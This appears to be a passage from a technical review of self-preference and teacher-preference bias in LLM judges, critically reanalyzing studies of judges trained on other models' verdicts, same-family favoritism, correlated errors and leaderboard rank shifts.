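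Whether the *judge* can tell which answer is right may matter more. A judge can often check a short calculation by working through it, but it can't run a program in these tests. It has to assess the code by reading it, so comments, layout and the accompanying explanation may carry more weight. This would explain why programming and mathematics ended up at opposite ends, and giving the judge the results of running each program would be an easy way to test it. Ties could also be inflating the programming score, if most of the programming questions came from Arena-Hard.

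Li and colleagues also sorted the judges' reasons for their verdicts into nine categories and calculated a score for each. Completeness scored lowest, at 27.9 percent, and fairness highest, at 32.4 percent, which they again read as a contrast between objective and subjective criteria. But factuality, surely the most objective criterion on the list, scored 29.2 percent, higher than clarity and richness. The nine scores also span less than five points, so there isn't much of a contrast.

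## Judges trained on another model's output

The experiments with known teachers tested whether a judge favors models trained on its output. A judge might also favor the model whose output it was trained on. For example, if a company trains a small judge on GPT-4's verdicts and then uses it to rank GPT-4 among other models, the judge may overrate GPT-4.

### Why developers train their own judges

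Running a strong commercial model as a judge gets expensive at scale. *Our Own Jev* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how PayPal sorted about 148,000 records of AI coding sessions to choose training data. One pass with a leading commercial model would have cost about $1,000 and taken 73 hours, and PayPal wanted to repeat it whenever new sessions arrived or the categories changed. So it had a commercial model label a small sample and trained its own judge on the labels. That judge costs about one percent as much to run.

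Cost was one reason. Another was that the transcripts contain source code and internal network addresses that PayPal did not want to send outside the company. A provider can also change a hosted model without telling its users. *SLMJury* (2026), a comparison of 16 small judges, raises the same concerns.

Developers have been training judges on other models' output for a few years. According to *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024), they trained PandaLM, an early small judge, on GPT-3.5's verdicts, and JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus on GPT-4's. These judges roughly matched GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in accuracy, but mostly on test data built the same way as their training data.

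A test like that can't detect a bias that the judge shares with its teacher. If GPT-4 wrongly prefers its own answer and the small judge makes the same mistake, the test marks the judge correct. PayPal's evaluation has the same limitation because it measures agreement with the commercial model's labels. Favoritism matters less there, though, because the judge only sorts sessions by topic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for developers, advises checking such judges against independent human ratings.

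### How the preference reaches the judge

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, call the problem teacher preference bias. A typical training example for a judge contains a question, two answers, a written comparison of them and a verdict. The teacher model writes the comparison and the verdict, and in several popular datasets GPT-4 also wrote some of the answers. If GPT-4 tends to favor its own answers, some of its verdicts wrongly favor them and its comparisons give reasons for those verdicts, so the new judge learns to reproduce both the errors and the reasons.

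For pairs in which the teacher wrote one of the answers, Liu and colleagues define the bias as

$$P(\text{judge picks the teacher's answer}) \gg P(\text{the teacher's answer is better})$$

This definition compares the judge's verdicts with the correct ones rather than with another judge's, so it doesn't count a strong teacher's deserved wins as bias. The drawback is that someone has to know which answer is better.

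One of the training examples, a task to fact-check two claims about how the Earth would recover if humans disappeared, shows what a judge might learn. One answer assessed each claim once, briefly. The other marked the second claim "Not quite correct" and, a few lines later, "Could not tell". GPT-4 chose the self-contradictory answer and praised its depth and citations, although that answer cited no sources. The example doesn't identify who wrote either answer, so it shows a preference for detail, but not necessarily for GPT-4's own text.

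### The experiment

Liu and colleagues trained several judges from the same starting model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. They trained one on GPT-4's comparisons and verdicts from two public collections of questions and answer pairs, AutoJ-pairwise and Preference Collection. They then had GPT-3.5 judge the same pairs and trained a second judge on its output. The two judges share a starting model, questions and answers, so they differ only in which model's judgments they were trained on.

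The main test was a filtered version of the OffsetBias dataset. In each pair, another model wrote the better answer, and GPT-4 wrote the worse one under instructions to go off topic, leave things out or include errors. Guessing would score 50 percent, so a judge that scores lower tends to pick GPT-4's flawed answers. Liu and colleagues also measured the judges' agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench and with votes from Chatbot Arena. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for judges trained on AutoJ-pairwise.

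| What the Mistral judge learned from | OffsetBias | MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.2 | 57.1 | 46.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.9 | 69.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 71.5 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4 | 18.2 | 70.0 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4, corrected with GPT-3.5 | 39.1 | 71.5 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4, corrected with Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 | 71.6 | 60.8 |

The judge trained on GPT-4's output chose the better answer in 18.2 percent of the OffsetBias pairs, compared with 26.9 percent for the judge trained on GPT-3.5's output. With Preference Collection, the scores were 25.3 and 31.4 percent. The judge trained on GPT-4's output did at least as well as the other on both human benchmarks, so its lower scores here aren't explained by its being a worse judge in general.

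The 18.2 percent overstates the effect of GPT-4's teaching, though. Mistral scored only 32.2 percent before any of this training, so more than half of the shortfall from 50 percent was already there. The effect of using GPT-4 rather than GPT-3.5 as the teacher is the gap between the two students, 8.7 points with one collection and 6.1 with the other.

Even that gap may come from overvaluing detail in anyone's answers rather than from favoring GPT-4. GPT-4 wrote all the flawed answers in the test, so either bias would produce the same low score. Giving the judges similar flawed answers from a different model would separate the two explanations. GPT-4's own score on this test would show whether the small judge copied its teacher's bias or developed a stronger one, but Liu and colleagues don't report it.

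To find out which part of the training data carries the bias, the researchers kept only the examples on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict. The judges trained on the two models' outputs then differed only in the written comparisons they learned from. The judge trained on GPT-4's output still did worse on OffsetBias than the one trained on GPT-3.5's, by 5.0 points with AutoJ-pairwise and 7.3 with Preference Collection, so the written comparisons must carry some of the bias.

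The evidence that verdicts carry some of the bias is much weaker than the evidence that written comparisons do. Liu and colleagues conclude that verdicts carry some because the gap was smaller once the verdicts matched, but this was true only for AutoJ-pairwise. For Preference Collection, the gap grew from 6.1 points to 7.3. The AutoJ-pairwise gap shrank because GPT-3.5's student got worse, falling from 26.9 to 23.0 percent, while GPT-4's student stayed at about 18.

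### Correcting the training data

The proposed remedy, AGDe-Judge, adds a second model, called the assistant, which is supposed to have no bias toward the teacher's answers. Liu and colleagues tried GPT-3.5 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in this role.

The first stage removes doubtful verdicts. The assistant judges the same answer pairs as GPT-4, and the method uses DPO to train a separate small model, Llama-2-7B, on the examples where the two agree. It then computes a margin for each of GPT-4's verdicts. The margin is the quantity in brackets in the DPO formula, with GPT-4's choice as the preferred response, so a large margin means that the small model also clearly favors that choice. The method discards examples whose margin is below a threshold.

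In the second stage, the assistant lists the serious flaws in both answers and rewrites GPT-4's comparison to take them into account. Finally, Mistral trains on the remaining verdicts and the rewritten comparisons.

With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, the two corrections together raised the judge's OffsetBias score from 18.2 to 39.1 percent, which is still worse than random guessing. Filtering the verdicts alone raised it to 27.4 percent and rewriting the comparisons alone raised it to 33.5 percent, which again suggests that the comparisons are the more important source. Accuracy improved on five of six general benchmarks and fell slightly on the sixth.

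The result also depends heavily on the threshold. The score was 39.1 percent with a threshold of 5, 27.7 percent with 0, and 23.9 percent with 10. Since these scores come from the same test used to measure the method's success, the best one probably overstates that success somewhat.

It's also unclear how much of the improvement requires a correction. Mistral scored 36.0 percent on OffsetBias when it learned from Qwen alone, nearly as much as the 37.3 percent it reached with GPT-4's data corrected by Qwen. A developer who cared only about this bias could have chosen Qwen as the teacher. Keeping GPT-4 and correcting its data raised general accuracy by 2.4 to 4.6 points on four of the six benchmarks.

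The assistants may not be neutral either. GPT-3.5 belongs to the same family as GPT-4, and training on its verdicts lowered Mistral's OffsetBias score from 32.2 percent to 26.9 percent. An assistant that rewrites the comparisons also becomes a second teacher and could pass on a preference for its own answers. Liu and colleagues checked for this with GPT-3.5 and reported no additional bias.

### Judges trained on ordinary answers

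A judge's training data usually includes far more answers than verdicts. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) tested whether the source of those answers affects how a model judges. Schaffelder and Gatt fine-tuned the instruct versions of two Meta models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, on answers to the questions in Dolly, a public collection of about 15,000 questions with human-written answers. One version of the training data kept the human answers, another used answers from a single Llama model, and a third mixed answers from four models by different developers.

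The resulting judges compared summaries of 100 news articles written by the original Llama models, several rival models and people. They saw each pair of summaries in both orders. The self-preference score is the average probability of choosing Llama's summary minus the average for the rival models' summaries. A second score, for preferring machine-written text, is the average for all the models' summaries minus the average for the human ones. For both scores, zero means no preference. The ranges for the 70B judge cover training on answers from small, medium and large models.

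| Fine-tuning data | Self-preference, 8B | Self-preference, 70B | Machine over human, 8B | Machine over human, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.258 | 0.238 | 0.558 | 0.620 |
| One Llama model's answers | 0.193 | 0.122 to 0.179 | 0.368 | 0.598 to 0.613 |
| Several models' answers | 0.159 | 0.115 to 0.126 | 0.309 | 0.488 to 0.613 |
| Human answers | −0.013 | 0.060 | −0.013 | 0.498 |

These scores don't separate favoritism from quality, because Llama may have written better summaries than its rivals. But the summaries stayed the same, so changes in the scores come from changes in the judges. All the fine-tuned judges showed less self-preference than the original models, and training on human answers reduced it most.

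It would be a mistake to accept the apparent fix in the 8B result without checking whether the judge still works.

After training on human answers, this judge chose every source's summaries between 49 and 51 percent of the time. A judge that always picked the first summary would get the same result, because each pair appears in both orders. When the same judge scored summaries one at a time on a five-point scale, the human ones averaged 3.65 and the models' averaged 4.05 or more, so its scores show a difference that its pairwise choices don't. Training on human answers also damaged the model in other ways, and in a separate test with harmful questions, the quality of its replies fell from 4.95 to 2.79 out of 5.

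The 70B judge is better evidence because it still distinguished clearly between sources after training on human answers, choosing Qwen's summaries 68 percent of the time and those of Cohere's Command R+ 43 percent. Yet its self-preference fell from 0.238 to 0.060, and it now ranked Qwen's summaries above Llama's.

The judge's preference for machine-written summaries was much more persistent. It almost never chose human summaries before fine-tuning, and it chose them only 10 percent of the time after training on human answers. Some of this preference may be deserved, since the study has no independent human ratings of the summaries to rule that out. But the two preferences evidently don't change together, and a judge that has mostly stopped favoring its own model family may still put human writing at a disadvantage.

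Self-preference nearly disappeared when the judges scored summaries one at a time instead of choosing between them. Under this scoring, the 70B judge rated Qwen's summaries above Llama's in every condition, even before fine-tuning. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that a forced choice reveals small differences that don't show up in separate scores.

### Verdicts and answers as training data

The mixed training data allows a more direct check for teacher preference. The 8B judge trained on it learned from answers by Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Falcon, the same four models whose summaries it later compared. This judge did not favor Qwen, Gemma or Falcon more than the judge trained on Llama's answers did, as it should have if learning from a model's answers made a judge prefer that model. Qwen's share of wins was 53 percent instead of 54, and Gemma's and Falcon's shares were unchanged at 57 and 47 percent.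 Llama's share fell from 72 to 68 percent, while that of the human summaries rose from 21 to 25 percent.

Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that judges favored GPT-4's answers more after being trained on GPT-4's verdicts. The two studies suggest that a judge picks up a preference for its teacher more readily from the teacher's evaluations than from the teacher's ordinary answers. This conclusion is tentative because the studies used different models, tasks and measures, and each source supplied only part of the mixed data.

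*RewardBench 2* (2025) offers some supporting evidence from reward models, judges that give each answer a single numerical score. Reward models trained on preference data made for the Tulu models ranked Tulu's answers higher than reward models trained on another dataset did. The Tulu data included answers sampled from a Tulu model, but developers also used it to train later Tulu models, so the judges and the judged models had learned from the same preferences. Reward models also tended to favor answers from the model they were built on, whichever dataset they were trained on.

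Shared training can also reduce favoritism by making models more alike. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama and a Qwen model on the same conversations and had each judge its own answers against the other's. Compared with a panel of three other models, the two judges overrated their own answers by 2.1 and 1.1 percentage points. The companies' own instruct versions, which had different training, overrated theirs by 6.1 and 7.6 points.

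We can't infer much about large commercial judges from these experiments. Liu and colleagues studied the bias of only one teacher, GPT-4, and their judges had 7 billion parameters. The largest judge that Schaffelder and Gatt trained had 70 billion. Commercial models learn from a mixture of human text, other models' answers and several kinds of feedback, in proportions that their developers rarely publish. We can't predict the effect of that mixture from an experiment that changes one small dataset.

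In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested eight newer small judges for nine known biases. Like PayPal's judge, these models return a probability for each allowed verdict without writing any text. They left out self-preference because the models write no answers that they could favor, but a judge can still favor its teacher's answers. Written comparisons seem to pass on most of this bias, so such judges may inherit less of it if they learn from verdicts alone, but nobody has tested this.

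The two main studies also did not test whether a judge favors models that share its teacher. For example, a small judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts might favor other models trained on GPT-4's answers. Li and colleagues' inheritance experiments had a model judge its descendants, and Liu and colleagues had a student judge its teacher's answers.

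## Comparisons among existing models

The student models that Li and colleagues trained had at most 14 billion parameters, and leading commercial models are far larger. To study those larger models, researchers have to use them as released. They have several models judge answers from the same candidates and check whether judges give extra support to candidates related to them.

Comparing existing models requires no training, so it takes little compute, and it can include models whose weights aren't public. But researchers usually can't tell which models were trained on a judge's outputs, so they use a substitute. Most group models by product family. Others measure how similarly two models behave, usually by comparing their mistakes.

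### Telling favoritism from quality

Awuni and colleagues used four families of open models: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2, and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. Each family answered 194 prompts, giving six pairs of answers per prompt. A judge from each family then compared every pair in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. A candidate's support from a judge is the share of these comparisons it won, with ties counting as half a win.

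One simple way to test whether a judge favors its own model family is to compare its support for that family with its average support for the others. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 62.0 percent support and the other families an average of 46.0 percent, so it appears to favor Qwen. By the same test, the Yi judge looks fair, since it gave Yi 49.7 percent and the others 50.1 percent.

Qwen's answers were the strongest in the panel and Yi's were the weakest. Qwen averaged 54.4 percent from the other three judges, while Yi averaged only 42.1 percent. The Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family 7.6 points more than the other judges did. The two judges were equally partial, but the Yi judge's favoritism only brought Yi up to the average.

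The algebra shows what went wrong. Write the support that judge $j$ gives candidate family $c$ as

$$P(j,c)=\tfrac{1}{2}+b_c+\gamma_{jc}$$

where $b_c$ is the candidate's general strength and $\gamma_{jc}$ is whatever this particular judge adds or takes away. Comparing judge $f$'s support for its own family with its support for the other three gives $\tfrac{4}{3}(b_f+\gamma_{ff})$, which mixes strength with favoritism. If we keep the candidate fixed and compare judge $f$ with the other three judges, we get $\tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$, and the strength drops out.

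The table shows both comparisons, in percent and percentage points. The last column follows from the published support figures.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Lift, comparing judges | Apparent bias, comparing candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 | 5.7 |
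| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 | −0.4 |

The apparent bias in the last column correlated with the families' strength at 0.95. A correlation across four families is normally weak evidence, but here the formula predicts it. The lifts range from 3.4 to 8.4 points and don't follow strength in this way. The lifts and the last column have the same mean, 6.7 points, because the strengths cancel out across the panel. The mistake therefore doesn't affect a study that reports only the average, but it matters when someone wants to know *which* judges are biased.

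Even the lifts slightly overestimate favoritism. When the Qwen judge gives Qwen extra wins, it takes them from the other families, which lowers the average that we compare Llama's own judge with. If each judge takes its family's extra wins evenly from the other three, favoritism comes to about 7 points for Gemma, 6 each for Qwen and Yi, and 1 for Llama, with an average of 5. Llama's judge may not have favored Llama at all, which fits with how little LLaMA-3.3 favored its own students in the training experiments.

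Comparing judges on a fixed candidate still doesn't control for competence, since a judge may be better than others at recognizing the merits of answers from its own model family. Awuni and colleagues therefore had people compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. When the researchers added the human verdicts to a regression that predicts a judge's support, the estimated effect of belonging to the same family hardly changed (from 0.370 to 0.382, in log-odds). If the answers were really better in ways that only a judge from the same family noticed, adding the human verdicts should have reduced the estimate. This check is coarse, though, because two annotators agreed on only 266 of the 400 pairs.

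The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The effect was positive in all 72 variants of the analysis that kept these four families, but it ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Dropping the Qwen judge cut the average lift from 6.7 to 3.7 points. The judges changed their verdict in 55.4 percent of pairs when the order of the answers changed, and Gemma did so in 78.8 percent. Each pair with a changed verdict counts as half a win for both sides, which hides any favoritism there. Among pairs with consistent verdicts, the average lift was 21.1 points, but we shouldn't treat this as the true figure because those pairs are a selected group with a different mix of judges.

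### Families in other panels

Awuni and colleagues tested only older open models. Spiliopoulou and colleagues included commercial judges in a regression fitted to human ratings. All the GPT and Claude judges gave other models of their own family higher scores than the human ratings warranted, while the Llama and Mistral judges didn't. The effects were small, but so were the differences between models, since most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o differed by 0.02, which was about the size of the judges' bias toward their own answers. The results changed little when ratings by judges from other families replaced the human ones.

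Human ratings are still subjective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this by using tasks that a program can check. The judge gave a yes-or-no verdict on one criterion at a time. For programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, each criterion was a test that the code had to pass. The judge read the code and predicted whether it would pass, and running the code showed whether the judge was right.

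The study's main measure covers only the tests that an answer actually failed. It is the rate at which a judge wrongly passes failures by models in its own family, divided by the rate for unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no family preference. The table gives the ratios for the largest judge in each family and for OpenAI's smaller open model, GPT-oss-120B. IFEval tests whether answers follow instructions such as "no commas", which a program can also check. HealthBench consists of medical conversations, for which the study had to use a majority vote of five judges as a substitute for the true results.

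| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.16 | 11.91 | 1.37 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.50 | 8.95 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.10 | 1.62 | 0.89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.11 | 1.20 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

So judges favor models from their own family even when answers are objectively right or wrong. But the two huge ratios need careful interpretation. GPT-5's verdicts on code were right 97 percent of the time, so it rarely passed failing code from any model, and a ratio between two small rates can be large even when there are few wrong verdicts. OpenAI also had only two models in the study, so GPT-5's "family" consists only of GPT-oss-120B.

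A strong model's failures may also be so subtle that any judge would miss them. Pombal and colleagues examined this for judges scoring their own code by comparing answers that were about equally hard to judge. GPT-5's ratio for its own code fell from 20 to zero in the easiest of four difficulty bands, and to between 7 and 15 in the other three. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell from 6 to between 1 and 2 in the two hardest bands, where it was no longer distinguishable from no bias. Difficulty evidently explains some of the excess, and probably some of the family ratios too.

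On HealthBench, the Llama and Claude judges were less likely to overrate models from their own family than unrelated models. The reference included a vote from the largest judge of each family, which makes any bias look smaller than it is. Still, together with the results above, this result suggests that family preference isn't a fixed property of a judge. Claude judges showed it on code and in Spiliopoulou and colleagues' data, but not on HealthBench.

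For more recent models, the best evidence comes from medicine. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 620 questions from practicing physicians to eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with authorship hidden. The main measure is the average rank an answer received from the other seven judges minus the rank it received from the model that wrote it. This holds the answer fixed, as Awuni and colleagues recommend.

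All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.22 for GPT-5.6 Terra, and 0.32 for the smaller of the two Qwen models. Showing the judges which model had written each answer reduced the average gap by about 0.09 places. When the models ranked their own conversations with a simulated patient, the average gap was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

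Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but ranked them more than two places higher. It scores answers harshly in general, and its own less harshly. Comparing its scores with another judge's, as the simple definition of preference leakage does, would therefore hide the bias.

For preference leakage the sibling models matter more than self-preference does, and here the study is more informative than it seems. The two judges from an answer's own family ranked it 1.27 places higher, on average, than the six judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues say that they can't separate this from self-preference, because one of the two judges is the answer's author. But if the sibling were neutral, averaging it with the author would cut the effect roughly in half, to about 0.6 places. Let $u$ be the number of places by which the author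 ranks the answer higher than the six outsiders do, and $v$ the same number for the sibling. The sibling is one of the seven other judges in the first measure, so the two published averages give

$$u-\frac{v}{7}=1.22 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{u+v}{2}=1.27$$

and therefore $u\approx1.4$ and $v\approx1.2$. If the family figure gives both judges equal weight, as its description implies, then the models favored their siblings' answers almost as much as their own. This is an average over four families, and one or two of them could account for most of it. The physicians' review of the answers is also unfinished, so we don't know whose ranking was closer to a doctor's. A study with one model per company couldn't get even this far, as *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) acknowledges about its own finding that judges were more lenient toward their own provider's model.

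Other evaluations give mixed results. In *Re-Search* (2026), each of three open judges rated its own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other two judges did. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test of models on scientific work, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its sibling GPT-5.6 Luna second of nine models, while the other two judges ranked Luna fourth. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to people in crisis, found no advantage for the eleven models that shared a developer with one of its three judges. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a visual reasoning benchmark, also detected no bias toward a judge's own vendor, but with only five models it could have missed a small bias.

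The null result in *DistressBench* shows that its panel of three judges was fair to those models, but individual judges may still have been biased. The panel scored by majority vote, so one biased judge could change the outcome only when the other two disagreed.

### Sharing the judge's mistakes

A judge can favor a related model without preferring its writing. If the judge has learned a false claim as fact, it will mark that claim as correct in any model's answer, and the models most likely to make the same claim are those trained on the same sources or on the judge's outputs.

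In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent expected by chance. On the second leaderboard, coming from the same company raised the agreement by 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6, after adjusting for the models' accuracy.

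The researchers then turned some of the models into judges in the simplest possible way, by using each judge's own answers as the answer key. The effect on a candidate's score follows from counting cases. The candidate gains a point that it doesn't deserve whenever it makes the same mistake as the judge, and loses a point that it does deserve whenever it is right and the judge is wrong:

$$\text{inflation}=P(\text{both choose the same wrong answer})-P(\text{candidate right, judge wrong})$$

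A candidate much weaker than the judge is seldom right where the judge is wrong, so its score tends to rise, while a stronger candidate loses points. Kim and colleagues found this pattern for every judge, and models from the judge's own company often gained the most.

These judges didn't see the candidates' reasoning, so style can't have affected their judgments. The experiment therefore shows that shared errors are enough to produce favoritism. But judges in practice read full answers, and a good explanation might lead a judge to correct its mistake, so we can't use the experiment to predict how much shared errors contribute in that setting.

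Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, came closer to normal judging. They needed a measure of similarity that doesn't simply rise with accuracy, because any two excellent models will agree on most questions. Let $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ be the probabilities that two models assign to option $o$ of a question. The observed agreement is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over a set of questions $D$:

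$$c_{\text{obs}}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{o}p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the same quantity for two imaginary models that are just as accurate but spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. The similarity is the excess agreement as a share of the largest possible excess:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

For example, suppose every question has five options and both models put an average of 80 percent of their probability on the right one. The expected agreement is $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2\times\tfrac14=0.65$. If the observed agreement is 0.72, then $\kappa=0.07/0.35=0.2$. A $\kappa$ of zero means the models agree no more than expected from their accuracy.

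Goel and colleagues calculated this for nine judges and 39 candidates, using 8,707 difficult multiple-choice questions. The candidates also answered the same questions without seeing the options, and the judges marked those answers right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41 percent and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51 percent.

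Across all the candidates, the correlation between similarity to the judge and the judge's score averaged 0.84. Much of this comes from accuracy, because weak models tend to be unlike strong judges and deserve lower scores. With accuracy held constant, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine judges and was significant for all of them. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest correlation, and it had also favored its own students least in the training experiments. The largest or newest judge in each family at most tied for the family's highest correlation, and in the Qwen and Llama families the correlation fell as judges became more capable.

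Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after the tendency of job interviewers to prefer candidates who resemble them. The evidence can also be explained without such a preference. Similarity here consists largely of making the same mistakes, and a judge without an answer key will accept mistakes that it would make itself. Kim and colleagues' counting argument predicts the same correlation for a judge with no preferences. Giving the judges an answer key would separate the two explanations, since any remaining favoritism would have to come from something other than shared errors.

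*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* looked for a more telling kind of shared error. Two models that both fail a very hard question may have nothing in common, but it is odd if both fail one that nearly every other model gets right. For each question $t$, let $Y$ be 1 if a model fails and 0 if it succeeds, let $p$ be its expected failure rate at that level of difficulty, and let $a_t$ be the share of the other models that succeed. The dependence index for models $i$ and $j$ is

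$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_t\,\bigl(Y_{i,t}Y_{j,t}-p_{i,t}\,p_{j,t}\bigr)$$

where $T$ is the number of questions. If 90 percent of the other models succeed, and each of our two should fail only 10 percent of the time, then a joint failure adds $0.9\times(1-0.01)=0.89$ to the sum. On a question that 20 percent get right, where each should fail 80 percent of the time, a joint failure adds only $0.2\times(1-0.64)=0.07$. A second index covers cases where both models fail and choose the same wrong option, and discounts wrong options that are popular with everyone.

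The study applied both indices to 18 models from six families, using questions in biology and psychology. Three of the models then judged the others' answers to questions in law and business. The study measured a judge's over-endorsement of a candidate by how much less often its approvals were correct for that candidate than for candidates in general. Over-endorsement correlated with the two indices at 0.51 and 0.52, and at 0.44 and 0.46 on a separate set of mathematics problems. Conventional measures of agreement mostly showed no significant relationship with over-endorsement.

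Predicting bias in one subject from errors in another is a good test, because a few odd questions can't explain the result. But the measure of over-endorsement has the same flaw as the naive comparison in Awuni and colleagues' data. If a judge approves 95 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, whoever wrote them, its approvals will be correct 97 percent of the time for a model that is right 90 percent of the time, but 76 percent of the time for a model that is right half the time. The weaker model looks over-endorsed, though the judge treats both alike. Weaker models also have more failures to share, which can raise their dependence indices. The reported correlations don't adjust for the candidates' accuracy, so some of the relationship may come from ability alone. Goel and colleagues' correlations do adjust for it, which makes them stronger evidence.

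A score that rises because of shared mistakes counts as preference leakage. If a student model learns a mistake from its teacher, and the teacher then marks it as correct, the student gets undeserved credit because of where its training data came from. Li and colleagues describe a different route, in which judges reward a familiar style. Shared mistakes should matter most on questions with a right answer, and style on questions without one.

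### From relatedness to distillation

None of these studies establishes whether the related models are alike because of shared architecture, shared data or direct teaching. A text's familiarity to the judge accounts for some of the lift that Awuni and colleagues found, but any of the three could make a text familiar.

The comparison group has the opposite problem, since models with different names may be related. Pombal and colleagues note that most models are probably somewhat related through distillation or similar data, and that how to measure this is an open question. Kim and colleagues found that Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models. A study that classified models by name would count them as unrelated.

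This kind of mislabeling makes family preference look smaller. If one of the three comparison judges for Qwen had been trained on Qwen's output and favored Qwen as much as Qwen's own judge did, the measured lift would fall by a third.

Model family is also a poor predictor of which judges make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that errors correlated at 0.42 on average among leading judges from different companies, and at 0.40 among three Gemini judges. The correlation was 0.07 for pairs of one leading judge and one small open judge.

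Capable models could converge on their own, so the high figure across companies is not necessarily a sign that the leading models learned from one another. They learn from much the same public text, and the few questions they still get wrong probably include ambiguous ones and ones where the answer key is mistaken. Kim and colleagues found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more accurate, as did Goel and colleagues. Hossain and colleagues found that allowing for question difficulty made little difference, and they did not identify the cause.

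A comparison among existing models could reveal more about distillation if it included models with a documented teacher. DeepSeek made several public models by training Qwen and other base models on answers from its model R1. Researchers could have R1 and an unrelated judge compare one of these students with an ordinary assistant built on the same base, and see whether R1 favors its student more than the other judge does. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) found traces of R1's phrasing in two such students and in all twelve models it tested that other developers had built from them, so the comparison could also include models built from R1's students.

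Finding an unrelated judge would be the harder part, because most leading models may already have learned from one another. For this reason, the experiments in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) mostly paired teachers and students from different American companies, where legal terms limit distillation.

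## Leaderboards, a null result and the question of answer quality

When no language model is clearly unrelated to the others, people can serve as the comparison judge, and some public leaderboards already collect their votes. Li and colleagues compared the rankings of 41 models on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where people vote on the answers, and on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the judge is GPT-4 Preview, an OpenAI model from November 2023. If this judge favors models trained on GPT output, those models should rank higher on AlpacaEval than on LMArena.

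### GPT-4's students on two leaderboards

Li and colleagues treated three sizes of Vicuna, an open model from 2023, as students of GPT-4. The Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, compared with one place higher for GPT-4 Preview itself. Li and colleagues conclude that preference leakage substantially affects real leaderboards, and does so more than self-preference.

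Four models are too few to support that conclusion. An average rise of 1.33 places across the three Vicuna models is four places in total, and one of those models could account for all four. The self-preference figure comes from one model moving by one place.

Models also change places for ordinary reasons, since the two leaderboards use different questions and GPT-4 disagrees with people about many things. Suppose that the rankings agree very closely, with a rank correlation $\rho$ of 0.98. For $n$ models, the average squared change in rank is

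$$\frac{(1-\rho)(n^2-1)}{6}$$

With 41 models, the mean squared change in rank is 5.6, so a typical model moves by about 2.4 places. The average change for three randomly chosen models would typically be about 1.4 places up or down, so chance could easily produce an average rise of 1.33.

The Vicunas were also near the bottom, at 28th, 36th and 39th in the paper's list of models, which seems to follow the LMArena ranking. A model in 39th place can rise by 38 places but fall by only two, so random changes in rank tend to move it up. GPT-4 Preview is fifth and could rise by at most four.

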